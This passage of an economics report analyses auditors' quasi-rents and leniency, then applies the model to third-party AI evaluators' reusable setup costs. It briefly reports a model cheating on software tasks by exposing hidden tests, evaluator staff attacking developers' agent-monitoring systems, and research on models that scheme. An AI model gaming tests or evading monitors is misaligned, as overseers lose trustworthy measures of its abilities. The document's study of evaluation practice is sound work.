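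A change of auditor can help to separate the two. Suppose a company pays 130 where similar companies pay 100.

- If the extra 30 covers hidden work, any new auditor will have to do that work too and will charge about 130.
- If the 30 comes from something peculiar to the old auditor, such as its own inefficiency, the new fee will be about 100.
- If the 30 is a rent that the next incumbent can earn as well, competing bidders will give up its value in advance, and the first fee will fall far below 100.

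The test is very sensitive to the last possibility. If only 3 of the 30 were rent, a bidder would expect to earn 3 a year from the second year on, which is worth 30 today at a 10 percent discount rate. It could then offer its first audit at 127 − 30 = 97, which would eliminate the whole excess.

When US companies moved from one Big Four firm to another between 2001 and 2012, the unexplained part of their audit fees carried over about as fully as when they kept the same auditor. When they moved to a smaller firm, somewhat less carried over, but still most of it. This suggests that unexplained high fees are mainly payment for work that researchers can't observe, so studies that use them to measure rents are mostly measuring that work.

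That conclusion depends on bidders competing away future rents. If the Big Four compete only weakly, a new auditor can charge the same high fee as the old one from the start, and a profit common to both auditors will carry over to the new fee just as a common cost does. The test also can't detect a rent that every client pays. If all companies paid 5 percent too much, the predicted fee would include the excess, and no company's overpayment would stand out.

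To measure these rents more closely, researchers need to know what auditors spend. In *Profit Persistence in the U.S. Audit Market* (2020, published in the *Journal of Accounting Research* in 2025), Ciconte and Kitto used confidential data from the US audit regulator on Big Four engagements from 2008 to 2016. The data included realization rates, the share of their standard hourly charges that auditors actually collect. They compared each engagement's profitability with that of all others in the same year and tested whether unusually profitable engagements stayed that way, as Going Concern's *Fewer Auditors in the Game, Perfectly Fine Audits?* explains. In a fully competitive market, rivals would soon undercut the auditors earning these profits, but the profits persisted, both for engagements and for whole offices.

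At least some Big Four auditors earn more than competition would allow, which weakens the assumption behind the test of unexplained fees. But a measure of profit relative to the average can't show how large the average rent is, and persistent profit doesn't have to come from lock-in. Where profits persisted, auditors spent fewer hours and did better audits. Ciconte attributes this to skills and processes that these auditors have built up and rivals can't copy, so clients would lose by leaving. The resulting rent resembles the rent from lower costs in Gigler and Penno's model as much as it resembles DeAngelo's.

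British accounts give a rough idea of how profit varies by type of audit firm. *Audit-Firm Profitability* (Chen, Elemes and colleagues, 2022) linked the accounts of the largest UK audit firms to those of their clients. The Big Four had higher profit margins than the smaller firms, and their profitability rose with the size and complexity of the client. This fits the idea that large, complicated companies have fewer auditors to choose from. However, a profit margin can understate the quasi-rent because it deducts a share of office rent and training costs that the firm would still have to pay if it lost one client.

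In an earlier summary, Kitto and Ciconte report that audit offices with more persistent profits are less likely to lose clients. Each client is worth more to such an office because the office can expect to collect its surplus for longer, whether that surplus comes from better work or from clients' reluctance to switch auditors.

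## Whether auditors with more to lose report more leniently

If DeAngelo is right, an auditor should, all else equal, be more lenient with a client when it has more to lose by offending that client. Nobody outside the audit firm can observe how much it has to lose, so researchers compare auditors' reports with something that should vary with that amount. Most use the client's share of the auditor's fees, and a few use the time the auditor has left with the client.

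Researchers also need a sign of leniency. Going-concern warnings are one, but they apply only to companies in trouble. Another comes from accruals, the part of a company's profit that has not yet come in or gone out as cash. For example, sales on credit count towards this year's profit, minus an estimate of the amount customers will never pay. Managers who want a higher profit can choose an optimistic estimate, and a strict auditor will object. Researchers predict each company's normal accruals from figures such as its sales and fixed assets, and treat the rest, its abnormal accruals, as a rough measure of how much freedom the auditor allowed. The measure is rough because a company whose business has changed can also have large abnormal accruals.

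### Important clients and less important ones

Reynolds and Francis reasoned that an audit office might go easy on a client that brings in much of its income, or be stricter with it because a failed audit of an important client does more damage. They measured the importance of each of 6,747 companies to its audit office by dividing the logarithm of the company's sales by the sum of the logarithms of sales for all the office's listed clients.

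Among the 2,439 companies with a loss or negative cash flow, more important clients were somewhat more likely to get a going-concern warning, after allowing for financial distress, company size and earlier warnings. The effect is small and falls just short of statistical significance at the usual 5 percent level. The estimate implies that a client's chance of a warning rises from 9.2 percent to about 10.2 percent if it makes up 13 percent of its office's total instead of 3 percent.

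The result for accruals was more certain. Across 4,952 companies, the average size of abnormal accruals, whether they raised or lowered profit, was 8.7 percent of assets. They were about 0.4 percentage points smaller when the client made up ten percentage points more of its audit office's total. Auditors seem to have limited both kinds of accruals at important clients. Francis, who held a university chair named after KPMG, sent the paper to the SEC in September 2000, when the agency was considering a ban on selling consulting to audit clients. In his covering letter, he described auditors as "tougher" on their larger clients.

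The measure of importance weakens this conclusion. Logarithms greatly shrink differences in size. If an office has two clients, one with sales of $10 million and one with $1 billion, the smaller client counts for 40 percent of the office's total. A client's score therefore depends mainly on how many clients its office has, so the study largely compares small offices with big ones. The results held when Reynolds and Francis left out offices with fewer than three clients or at least a hundred, but an office with five clients may still differ from one with fifty in ways unrelated to dependence.

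In *Client Importance, Non-audit Services, and Abnormal Accruals*, Chung and Kallapur (2003) studied 1,871 clients of the five largest audit firms. They compared each client's fees with the audit firm's US revenue and with an estimate of the local office's revenue. Neither ratio had a statistically significant link with abnormal accruals. They also found no significant link when they looked separately at companies grouped by their incentives to manipulate profits, the quality of their governance and their auditors' expertise. Yang and Guan, using 1,605 observations from 2002 and 2003, found that more important clients had lower abnormal accruals, mostly because auditors held back accruals that would have raised profits.

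At smaller audit firms, by contrast, Zhang (2011), in *Three Essays in Audit Quality*, found that before the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, clients that provided more of a firm's fees had higher abnormal accruals. The link was strongest at the very smallest firms. It disappeared after the Act, and at the four largest firms it did not exist in either period. This pattern is consistent with auditors weighing what they would lose if the client left against what they would lose if caught reporting leniently. A small firm has few other clients to lose, so it depends more on damages and penalties to keep it honest, and the Act raised those. But the Act also gave audit committees control over the auditor and restricted consulting, so it may have worked by making dismissal less likely.

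Zhang found no sign that dependent auditors held back going-concern warnings before or after the Act, and suggests that failing to warn of a coming bankruptcy is too risky for the auditor. Accepting a generous estimate that stays within accounting rules is much easier to defend.

### Why large clients are a poor test

None of these comparisons measures how much an auditor stands to lose, because a client can pay a large share of the auditor's fees and still bring in almost no quasi-rent, like the retailer with simple records in the earlier example. *The Association between Audit Quality and Abnormal Audit Fees* sought a closer measure of dependence in the part of the audit fee that a client's characteristics do not explain, but most of that part seems to pay for work that researchers cannot see.

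Large clients also expose their auditors to larger losses. Reynolds and Francis point out that if shareholders of General Motors had sued over a 10 percent fall in its market value, the claim would have exceeded the annual worldwide revenue of any of the five firms. Journalists and analysts watch large companies more closely, which may raise the chance that lenient reporting is discovered.

Suppose an auditor could lose 100 in damages over a small client with a stake of 20, and 800 over a large client with a stake of 80. As before, reporting a problem raises the probability of dismissal by 0.3, and the chance of discovery is 0.05. Ignoring any losses at other clients, reporting a problem has an expected cost of 6 at the small client and 24 at the large one, while bending the opinion has an expected cost of 5 and 40. The auditor therefore bends for the small client and reports on the large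 one, even though the large client's stake is four times as big. If that stake rose to 140 and the damages stayed the same, the auditor would bend for the large client too. A researcher who compared the original two clients without accounting for the difference in damages might wrongly conclude that dependence makes auditors stricter.

Future fees should be a better guide than current ones to what an auditor stands to lose. Aier, Jones and Schroeder (2013), in *A Case Against Mandatory Audit Firm Rotation*, cite a study by Blay and Geiger that found that clients with a going-concern warning went on to pay their auditor less than clients without one. Auditors may have withheld warnings from clients they expected to pay more. However, a company that gets a warning may also shrink and need a smaller audit, which would produce the same pattern.

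Finding no leniency in going-concern warnings is weak evidence against DeAngelo's argument, because a client's threat to leave is credible only if the client expects a more lenient successor. According to studies that Reynolds and Francis cite, companies that received a going-concern warning often changed auditors but did not get a better report from the new one, while companies whose auditors had been strict about accruals had some success in finding a more lenient auditor. An auditor therefore has more reason to fear dismissal over accruals than over a going-concern warning.

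### What a fixed term does to the stake

Comparing early and late audits of the same client avoids most of the problem of size. If the law limits how many years an auditor can serve a client, the auditor's stake in keeping the client shrinks to zero as the limit approaches, while the client may hardly change. *Mandatory Audit Firm Rotation and Audit Quality* (Cameran, Prencipe and Trombetta, 2016) studies Italy in a period when the limit was nine years.

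DeAngelo's model has no such limit, but one is easy to add. Suppose an auditor must leave after T years, and a client that switches earlier starts a new T-year term. In every later year of the term, the incumbent again charges the most the client will pay without leaving, so the client is equally well off staying or switching. The two choices therefore differ only in what they cost this year, and the later fee is F = F1 + S, as it is without a limit.

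A new auditor can collect the quasi-rent, F − A, for T − 1 years after the first. Competition again drives the value of the whole engagement to zero:

F1 − A − K + (F − A)·[1 − (1 + r)^−(T − 1)]/r = 0

Replacing F1 with F − S and solving for the quasi-rent gives

F − A = r·Q/[1 − (1 + r)^−T]

where Q is still (K + S)/(1 + r), the stake without a limit. An auditor with n years left after the current fee can lose n of these payments. Their present value is

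Stake with n years left = Q·[1 − (1 + r)^−n]/[1 − (1 + r)^−T]

The formula is this report's own extension and does not come from DeAngelo or the other studies. The table applies it to the running example, with Q = 45.45, a discount rate of 10 percent and a nine-year limit. The last column uses the same probabilities as before, for an auditor with only one client.

| Year of the term | Years left | Stake | Bending pays if damages are below |
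|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 42.1 | 253 |
| 3 | 6 | 34.4 | 206 |
| 5 | 4 | 25.0 | 150 |
| 6 | 3 | 19.6 | 118 |
| 8 | 1 | 7.2 | 43 |
| 9 | 0 | 0 | never pays |

The limit raises the yearly quasi-rent from 4.55 to 7.89, because the auditor has fewer years to recover its first-year loss. Even so, the stake is below 45.45 in every year, and it falls faster towards the end, by 12.4 between the sixth and eighth years compared with 7.7 between the first and third.

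A limit on terms also weakens the auditor's bond, because its stakes in other clients shrink too. An auditor with thirty other clients spread evenly over the nine years would have an average stake of 23.4 in each. In the original example, thirty other clients were just enough to deter an auditor that faced no damages. With the limit, the same auditor gains by bending its opinion for a client in any of the first five years, and reports problems only from the sixth year on. Cameran and colleagues cite a 1997 paper by Arruñada and Paz-Ares that similarly concludes that rotation reduces both the chance of catching an auditor that hides a problem and the penalty for hiding it.

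### Italian audits before a forced change

Until 2006, Italian listed companies hired an audit firm for three years and could renew the contract twice. In the running example, an auditor would have 34.4 at stake at the first renewal, 19.6 at the second, and nothing during the third contract. If the stake makes auditors lenient, they should be strictest during that last contract.

Cameran and colleagues tested this on 171 companies from 1985 to 2004 (1,184 company-years), all audited by large firms. They measured abnormal accruals through working capital, which is roughly the value of a company's stock plus what customers owe it, minus what it owes suppliers. If a company with sales of 100 and working capital of 20 raises its sales to 110, its working capital should rise to about 22. If it rises to 25 instead, the extra 3 is abnormal and may mean the company has overvalued its stock or counted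 sales too early.

Abnormal working capital averaged 1.1 percent of sales during the first contract, 0.3 percent during the second and −0.5 percent during the third and last. After allowing for differences between companies and years, it was 1.2 percentage points lower in the third contract than in the first. For the median company, with sales of €172 million, that is about €2 million. The difference between the first and second contracts was only 0.4 points, which could be due to chance. Companies also recognised bad news in their profits sooner during the third contract, and their share prices tracked reported profits more closely.

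The timing fits DeAngelo's argument, but auditors also learn about their clients over time. *Are there adverse consequences of mandatory auditor rotation*, by Cameran and co-authors, found that the quality of audited earnings was lower in the first three years after a change of auditor than later. An auditor will catch more problems in its eighth year than in its second because it knows the company better, even if it was equally willing to report them in both years. Italy's stock market regulator sometimes suspended audit partners for poor work, and 58 percent of these suspensions concerned auditors in their first three years with a client. That could reflect inexperience or a wish to please a new client.

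Auditors near the end of their term also know that a competitor will soon go through the client's accounts. This raises the chance that lenient reporting will be discovered just as the auditor's stake in the client disappears, so it is unclear from the accruals which of the two made auditors stricter.

Another problem is that most Italian companies kept their auditor for the full nine years, and Cameran and colleagues excluded 173 company-years involving a voluntary change. If renewal was nearly automatic, auditors had little reason to worry about losing clients. But it may have been automatic because auditors gave way whenever a client objected, and the study cannot distinguish between these possibilities.

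In 2006 Italy replaced the three renewable contracts with a single nine-year contract, so auditors no longer had to worry about renewal. This helps a little in working out why auditors improved towards the end. The improvement should have disappeared after 2006 if worry about renewal had made them lenient in the early years, but continued if they got better through learning or because a successor was on the way.

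Horton, Livne and Pettinicchio (2020), in *Empirical Evidence on Audit Quality under a Dual Mandatory Auditor Rotation Rule*, found some evidence in accruals that Italian audits improved in the year before a forced change of audit firm between 1993 and 2005. They found none between 2006 and 2012. This difference favours DeAngelo's explanation only weakly, because in 2006 Italy also began to require a new audit partner every six years, and its listed companies had switched to international accounting standards the year before. The later period contained only 76 forced changes, so the researchers could easily have missed a modest improvement.

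The rule on partners had a clearer effect. Horton and colleagues found that three accounting measures of managers' discretion were 26 to 36 percent lower when a new partner took over, and that also changing the audit firm brought no further improvement. A new partner from the same firm does not change what the firm would lose if the client left, so the improvement more likely comes from a fresh look at the accounts or from weaker personal ties, unless the old partner's own pay depended on keeping the client.

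### Last audits in the United States

US companies can keep an audit firm for as long as they like, but an auditor often knows or suspects that it is doing its last audit for a client. Aier and colleagues matched 1,659 companies that changed auditors the following year with 1,659 that seemed equally likely to but did not, using data from 2001 to 2009. In at least 15 percent of the changes, the company had dismissed its auditor by the day it filed the audited accounts.

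In their final year with a client, auditors raised their fees by about 7 percent more than auditors at the matched companies did. They were 3.7 percentage points more likely to issue a going-concern warning, in a sample where about 20 percent of companies received one. The published version, *An examination of the terminal year in an auditor-client relationship* (Aier, Jones and colleagues, 2024), also found more adverse opinions on companies' internal controls. Aier and colleagues conclude that departing auditors are less likely to yield to client pressure.

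The 2013 draft reports that companies were 5.1 percentage points more likely to later correct the accounts from the auditor's final year, compared with an average correction rate of about 11 percent for the whole sample. The draft suggests that auditors moved their best people to clients they were keeping, charged the departing client more, and issued going-concern warnings partly to protect themselves from lawsuits. Some of these warnings may have been excessive, since all the companies that received them survived into the following year, but a warning only expresses doubt about survival, so a company can survive after a reasonable one.

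Both results can be true if one separates finding problems from reporting them, as DeAngelo did. An auditor with no future income to protect has less reason to hide what it finds, but also less reason to look hard. The draft cites Korean research in which auditors worked fewer hours in the year before a forced change and their audits did not improve. It also cites a US study of auditors that had lost the annual audit but stayed on to review the quarterly accounts. These auditors did better reviews than usual, so losing a client does not always make an auditor careless.

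Cause and effect may also run the other way. A company may dismiss its auditor for issuing a going-concern warning, which makes that audit the last. Matching companies by their likelihood of changing auditors reduces this problem only as far as the researchers can predict a change, and they would miss a quarrel that never appears in the accounts.

An auditor that resigns is more likely than one that is dismissed to have known it was leaving, and going-concern warnings increased more before resignations (6.2 percentage points) than before dismissals (2.8 points). But auditors tend to resign from clients they consider risky, and risky clients deserve more warnings, so the larger increase may reflect the clients' risk. Later corrections were also more common after resignations. The Italian data avoid this problem because the law there fixed the auditor's departure date in advance.

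### Laboratory audit markets

In a laboratory, researchers can set future profits and see exactly when a report is false. *A Multiperiod Model and Experimental Evidence of Independence and “Lowballing”* used laboratory markets because data from real audits lacked important variables. Sellers in these markets misreported only when it was profitable, as DeAngelo's argument predicts.

Dopuch and King (1996) studied low-balling, or charging less than cost to win work. Participants checked assets on behalf of the people selling them, and low-balled in some of the markets. Low-balling noticeably reduced the quality of their checks only when the discounts were large and the participants had no competitive market for their services.

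The main result agrees with DeAngelo's view that a first-year loss is sunk and should not affect later decisions. The exception is harder to interpret, because a large early loss may come with large later profits, which would give auditors more to lose, or participants may have tried to win back what they had lost. If they were trying to win it back, the Commission on Auditors' Responsibilities would have been partly right to blame the loss.

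Other experiments varied how long the auditor could stay. Aier and colleagues describe one by Dopuch, King and Schwartz (2001), in which participants were less willing to issue biased reports when rotation limited their time with a client. In another, by Arel, Brody and Pany (2006), practising accountants were more likely to object to a breach of accounting rules when told that the audit firm would soon have to leave. Neither experiment gave auditors the chance to learn about a client over several years, so learning cannot explain these results, though it might explain those from Italy. But in both experiments, the researchers made the incentives obvious. Outside the laboratory, auditors can tell themselves that a generous estimate is reasonable, which may make it easier to give in to a client.

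### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat that could pollute heavily had to hire and pay a private auditor to measure their emissions and report them to the state regulator. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) worked with the regulator to test new rules over two years. They randomly assigned 473 factories to either the new rules or the usual system.

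Under the usual system, auditors tended to report emissions just below the legal limit. They recorded only 7 percent of factories as exceeding the limit for airborne particles, while independent measurements showed that 59 percent did. The measurements were simple enough that incompetence is a poor explanation, and random mistakes would not have clustered just below the limit.

In the other group, the researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random and paid the auditor a fixed fee from a central fund. Other technicians repeated some of the measurements as a check, and in the second year the auditors earned more if their readings were accurate. These auditors were about 80 percent less likely to report a factory as complying when it was not. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time, and they too reported more truthfully under the new one. The factories then cut their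 emissions, probably because they could no longer count on a false report.

The trial is strong evidence that incentives affect what auditors report, but it does not isolate the effect of what an auditor stands to lose. Random assignment removed the factory's power to dismiss its auditor, so an unwelcome reading no longer put future work at risk. Repeating the measurements also raised the chance of catching a false reading. In the running example, an auditor with thirty other clients and no damages to fear is indifferent between reporting and not reporting, so any fall in the dismissal effect or rise in the chance of discovery would be enough to make it report.

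The trial also cannot settle whether the Commission on Auditors' Responsibilities was right to care about who chooses the auditor and not about who pays, because the factories in Gujarat lost control over both at once. A trial that paid auditors centrally but let factories choose them would have tested the commission's view directly.

### Vehicle emissions tests

Car owners in New York State take their vehicles to private garages for regular emissions tests. Start-up and switching costs are close to zero, so in DeAngelo's model the garages would have no reason to be lenient.

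Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013), in *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, analysed about 28 million vehicle tests at more than 11,000 garages and found signs of leniency. Garages with more competitors nearby passed more cars and were more likely to lose the customers whose cars they failed. Those lost customers are direct evidence that an unwelcome report can reduce an inspector's future business. Because the study compares garages in different places, unmeasured differences among the cars could explain some of the gap in pass rates, but they do not as easily explain why customers left after a failed test.

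The income at risk here is an ordinary profit margin. The state limits what garages can charge for a test, so they cannot compete freely on price and may compete by testing leniently. Many garages also hope to sell repairs to the same customers.

Even a small margin can make leniency profitable if discovery is unlikely. Suppose a garage earns 15 above its costs on each yearly test, and half of its customers return each year. At a discount rate of 10 percent, one customer's future tests are worth 12.50. If failing the car raises the probability of losing the customer by 0.3, failing it costs the garage 3.75 on average. A garage that expects one false pass in a thousand to be discovered would gain by passing the car unless the penalty were at least 3,750.

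Nearby competitors make it easier for customers to switch, which in DeAngelo's model shrinks the incumbent's quasi-rent, but they also make disappointed customers more likely to leave. At these garages the second effect seems to have been stronger, probably because the price limit kept competition from eliminating the margin.

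## Which setup costs of AI evaluators carry over to the next model

A financial auditor can reuse most of what it learns about a company in the first year, because the company's subsidiaries, accounting system and most of its managers are the same in the second. The models an AI evaluator examines change much faster. Maier's *Both Columns, One Vendor* (2026) gives release dates for four versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus model between April 16 and September 22, 2026, an average of 53 days apart. If an evaluator had to start from nothing with each new model, it would have no head start over a newcomer, so its start-up costs would not give it any quasi-rents to lose.

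### One evaluation from contract to report

METR (2026) reported on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the published text. OpenAI gave METR access to the final version, a "railfree" version and the model's raw chain of thought, which is the reasoning it writes out before answering. This access was through an API, which lets outside software send prompts to a model and collect its answers. OpenAI also updated its answers to a questionnaire from an earlier METR pilot and supplied a guide to setting up Codex, its software for running models as coding agents.

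METR then ran the model on an existing set of software tasks, using its own harness, the program through which a model runs code and edits files. It had to check the results for cheating, such as a submission designed to reveal a task's hidden tests, before it could interpret the scores and write its report.

The setup work falls into four kinds, which differ in where the evaluator can use them again.

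| Setup work | In the GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation | Useful again for |
|---|---|---|
| General test suites | METR's software tasks and its own harness | Any developer's models |
| Tied to the developer | Nondisclosure agreement, questionnaire | OpenAI's later models |
| Tied to the model family | Fitting tests to the Codex harness | Later models that run in Codex |
| Tied to one version | Connecting to the test versions, learning how this model cheats | Another test of GPT-5.6 Sol |

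The line between setup work that carries over to the next model and work that doesn't is loose, since a trick METR caught in one model may help it catch tricks in the next. How much carries over also depends on the type of assessment. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), which describes practice among leading developers, distinguishes evaluators that apply their own methods from those that design a bespoke assessment or repeat the developer's tests. Evaluators that apply their own methods can rely largely on general test suites. Repeating a developer's tests may require a nearly identical version of the model and full documentation of the original procedure, so much of that work applies to only one version.

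### Test suites that work on any model

Evaluators can use general test suites without any relationship with the developer. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists fifteen evaluation reports, three of which, on DeepSeek and Qwen models, METR produced without the companies' involvement. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025, so the institute had many chances to reuse its tests.

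An evaluator that loses one developer as a client still has its test suite, and a rival with a comparable suite wouldn't need to build one before taking over. The cost of the suite therefore doesn't belong in K, and it doesn't allow the incumbent to charge the developer more than a rival would.

An evaluator can still depend on its clients to fund the upkeep of a test suite, much as an audit firm depends on its clients to pay staff it can't dismiss. If five developers each contribute $200,000 a year and one leaves, the evaluator has to find another client, but only a handful of companies build the most capable models.

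Maintaining tests is expensive because better models outgrow them. METR measures the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. For GPT-5.6 Sol, this was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure. If it counted cheating as success, the figure was more than 270 hours, far beyond the range in which METR trusts its test suite. By November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues were using new, harder tasks (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that good tests of models' hacking skills are becoming too expensive to build because they need ever more computing power. But a suite that has become too easy needs replacing for every developer, so the new one gives an evaluator no special advantage with any one of them.

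Even a general evaluation suite needs some fitting to each model, and that work is specific to the model's family or version. Epoch AI, a research group that runs benchmarks on many models, points out that choices such as prompt wording can change the result.

### Work that lasts only as long as one version

When a new model arrives, the incumbent has to find out which settings the model needs and read through its answers for unfamiliar behaviour. A rival would have to do the same work, so the incumbent can't charge extra for it, however much it costs. The work is in effect part of the recurring cost of each evaluation.

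Deeper access probably increases the share of setup costs that do not carry over to the next model. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three levels of access. With black-box access, an evaluator sends prompts and sees the output. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the probability the model gave to each piece of text, and white-box access covers the whole system. Charnock and colleagues expect deeper access to give more accurate results. However, a tool that reads one model's internal activity generally has to be refitted for a model with different weights.

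Version-specific work can also become outdated without a new release. *When LLM-Generated Refactorings Ripple* (2026) warns that a model accessed over the internet, or its infrastructure, may change while the model's name stays the same. Charnock and colleagues add that a developer may alter a model so much during a four-week evaluation that the version tested differs from the one the public receives.

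The incumbent does gain an advantage if somebody wants the same version assessed again. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's sabotage risk report for Claude Opus 4.6 in March 2026. It then assessed another Anthropic report on the same model. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* describes what it reused, including five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version of the sabotage report and answers to more than two dozen questions. A newcomer would have had to obtain all of this material.

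Suppose an evaluator spends $100,000 on setup that works for only one version, and there is a 30 percent chance that the developer will want a second test. A rival would have to spend $100,000 on the same setup, so the incumbent could charge up to that much above its own cost. Its expected gain is $30,000, which it loses if the developer drops it. Once the model is retired, the evaluator no longer has this gain to lose. *Verification-Time Dependency on a Disappearing Evaluator* (2026) counted 22 model retirements and found a median life of 16.45 months, with 17 of the models lasting less than two years. Some models are withdrawn much sooner. The provider used in *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) withdrew four of the eight model variants in the study a month after the measurements.

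### What an evaluator can reuse with the same developer

The cost of negotiating contracts is an obvious candidate. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers and evaluators usually negotiate confidential contracts case by case, with no standard form. Hurel and colleagues describe the security measures that come with access, some of which are the developer's responsibility, some the evaluator's and some shared. The evaluator's spending on contracts and security is part of K, and the developer's is part of S. But Hurel and colleagues recommend that access expire after a set time, so the two sides would have to redo some of the work for each model.

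Secure testing environments could carry over well. Developers want to keep their models from leaking, and *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) notes that evaluators also have test questions to keep secret from developers. Brundage and colleagues describe a trial in which Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute used protected hardware and the software PySyft to keep both sides' secrets, though only with small systems not in commercial use. Without a common system, an evaluator that adapts its tests to one developer's environment can reuse that work only with that developer.

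Evaluators also learn how a developer works and whom to ask. According to METR's list of its activities, one of its staff spent three weeks in early 2026 attacking the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents, and another did the same at OpenAI later that year with an employee of Redwood Research. Those systems may stay in use through several models. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) reports that in September 2026 both companies promised to embed outside evaluators with "employee-like" privileges, which should teach evaluators more about how each company works.

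Within a model family, an evaluator can reuse analysis as well as tools. In November 2025 METR treated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max as an incremental improvement on GPT-5, found no changes that mattered for the risks it was studying, and relied partly on its earlier conclusions. Work that carries over produces a quasi-rent only if competitors can't get it for free, and METR had published its GPT-5 report, so a rival could have started from the same conclusions.

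A developer may also have several evaluators. Both Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. If one of them could take over the other's work, it would already have contracts and contacts with the developer, and the incumbent's advantage would be smaller than K implies. But evaluators specialise. Apollo concentrates on whether models scheme against their users and developers, and that expertise is of limited help to a company that needs a test of hacking skills.

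### Adding the surviving share to the formula

In DeAngelo's model, an incumbent pays the start-up cost K only once. To adapt this to AI evaluators, let each period be one new AI model, and let φ be the share of K that is still useful for the next one. This extension is not in her papers.

A newcomer spends A + K on its first model. The incumbent spends A plus whatever it has to redo, which is (1 − φ)K. The incumbent's advantage is the difference:

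(A + K) − [A + (1 − φ)K] = φK

The incumbent pays the (1 − φ)K every time, so it acts as a recurring cost. In the original formula for the stake, φK therefore takes the place of K:

Q = (φK + S)/(1 + r)

Suppose K is $200,000, S is $50,000 and r is 5 percent per release, or roughly 10 percent a year if a new model comes out every six months. All three figures are assumptions.

| Share that survives, φ | Setup redone for each model | Advantage over a newcomer, φK | Quasi-rent per model | Stake, Q |
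|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0 | $200,000 | $11,905 | $238,095 |
| 0.25 | $150,000 | $50,000 | $4,762 | $95,238 |
| 0 | $200,000 | $0 | $2,381 | $47,619 |

With φ at 0.25, the evaluator spends $150,000 on setup for every model, but its stake is only 40 percent of what it would be if all the setup work carried over to the next model. Heavy spending on setup is therefore poor evidence of dependence. When φ is zero, the whole stake comes from S. S should include only the extra cost of a new evaluator, because the developer has to brief the incumbent on each model too.

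A value of 0.25 could arise as follows, again with invented figures.

| Setup work | Cost | Share that survives | Amount carried over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tied to the developer | $50,000 | 80% | $40,000 |
| Tied to the model family | $50,000 | 20% | $10,000 |
| Tied to one version | $100,000 | 0% | $0 |
| Total | $200,000 | 25% | $50,000 |

If the next model belonged to the same family and 80 percent of the family work survived, φ would rise to 0.4 and the stake to about $124,000.

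Evaluators don't test every model, so more of their work goes out of date between engagements. METR's list shows seven months between its last two joint evaluations with OpenAI. If a quarter of the setup carries over to each new release and the evaluator tests only every second model, about a sixteenth carries over from one test to the next, and the stake falls to roughly $60,000.

### How little time evaluators get

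The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI says at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. Charnock and colleagues report that outside evaluators had one week with Claude Sonnet 4 and one with Claude Sonnet 4.5. METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 on five tasks over 10 business days. According to Axios, evaluators sometimes get days where they used to get weeks, and they often share a single connection with other testers, which limits how much each can do.

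Evaluators have sometimes had longer access. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by miclchen, compiles the times that developers have disclosed and reports that testing of GPT-4o began about two and a half months before its launch in May 2024. Many developers disclose nothing, so the list may not be representative. Evaluators who get access seven days before a launch also don't necessarily spend all seven days testing.

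A short window makes carried-over work more valuable. Suppose setup takes a newcomer five days and an incumbent two. In a window of 20 business days, the newcomer has 15 days left for testing and the incumbent has 18, or 20 percent more. In a ten-day window, the newcomer has five and the incumbent has eight, or 60 percent more. This gives a developer another reason to stay with the incumbent, but only if it wants a thorough evaluation rather than a superficial one. The assumed $50,000 for S doesn't include this benefit.

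Short windows also reduce how much setup evaluators do. Charnock and colleagues say that evaluators with three weeks or less usually lack the time to design new methods or build tools for a particular model, so they rely on existing prompts and public benchmarks. If a longer window led them to build more tools, K would rise, but the stake would rise only to the extent that those tools worked on the next model.

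### What the published cost estimates leave out

Brundage and colleagues give the best available figures, which they call loose estimates "with very high uncertainty". At the lowest of their four levels of assurance, a limited audit of one system takes from a few weeks to a few months and might cost $300,000 to $600,000. At the second level, a more extensive audit that also examines company practices might cost $1 million or more. The two highest levels, which involve continuous access, might cost several million dollars a year.

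These are total costs, and the stake depends on how much of them is setup. In GAO's survey of financial auditors, a first audit cost 21 to 39 percent more than a repeat audit. If the same ratio held for the limited AI audit, and if the estimates describe a repeat engagement, K would be between $63,000 and $234,000. The assumed $200,000 is near the top of that range. No evidence shows that the ratio is similar, though, and because models change quickly, the cost difference between first and repeat evaluations may be smaller than it is for financial audits.

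Any estimate of φ is a guess, because the necessary cost figures are missing. As of December 2026, no evaluator had published what its first evaluation for a developer cost compared with the next, or how its setup work divides among developer, model family and model version, and no developer had published what it spends on bringing in a new evaluator. Charnock and colleagues list the items involved, including staff time for security, negotiation and supervision, but do not estimate their cost. Computing costs are also hard to determine, because companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic give METR free use of their models and METR takes no payment for its evaluations.

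### Shared software and AI agents

Brundage and colleagues expect automation and the reuse of infrastructure to make audits cheaper, although higher spending on computing may cancel the saving. AI agents can already do much of the programming involved. Kinniment and colleagues found that the best public models complete about half of software tasks that would take a skilled person 27 hours. Many of the jobs in fitting a test to a new model would probably take that person less time. Agents can't negotiate a contract or earn the trust of a developer's security team as easily as they can program.

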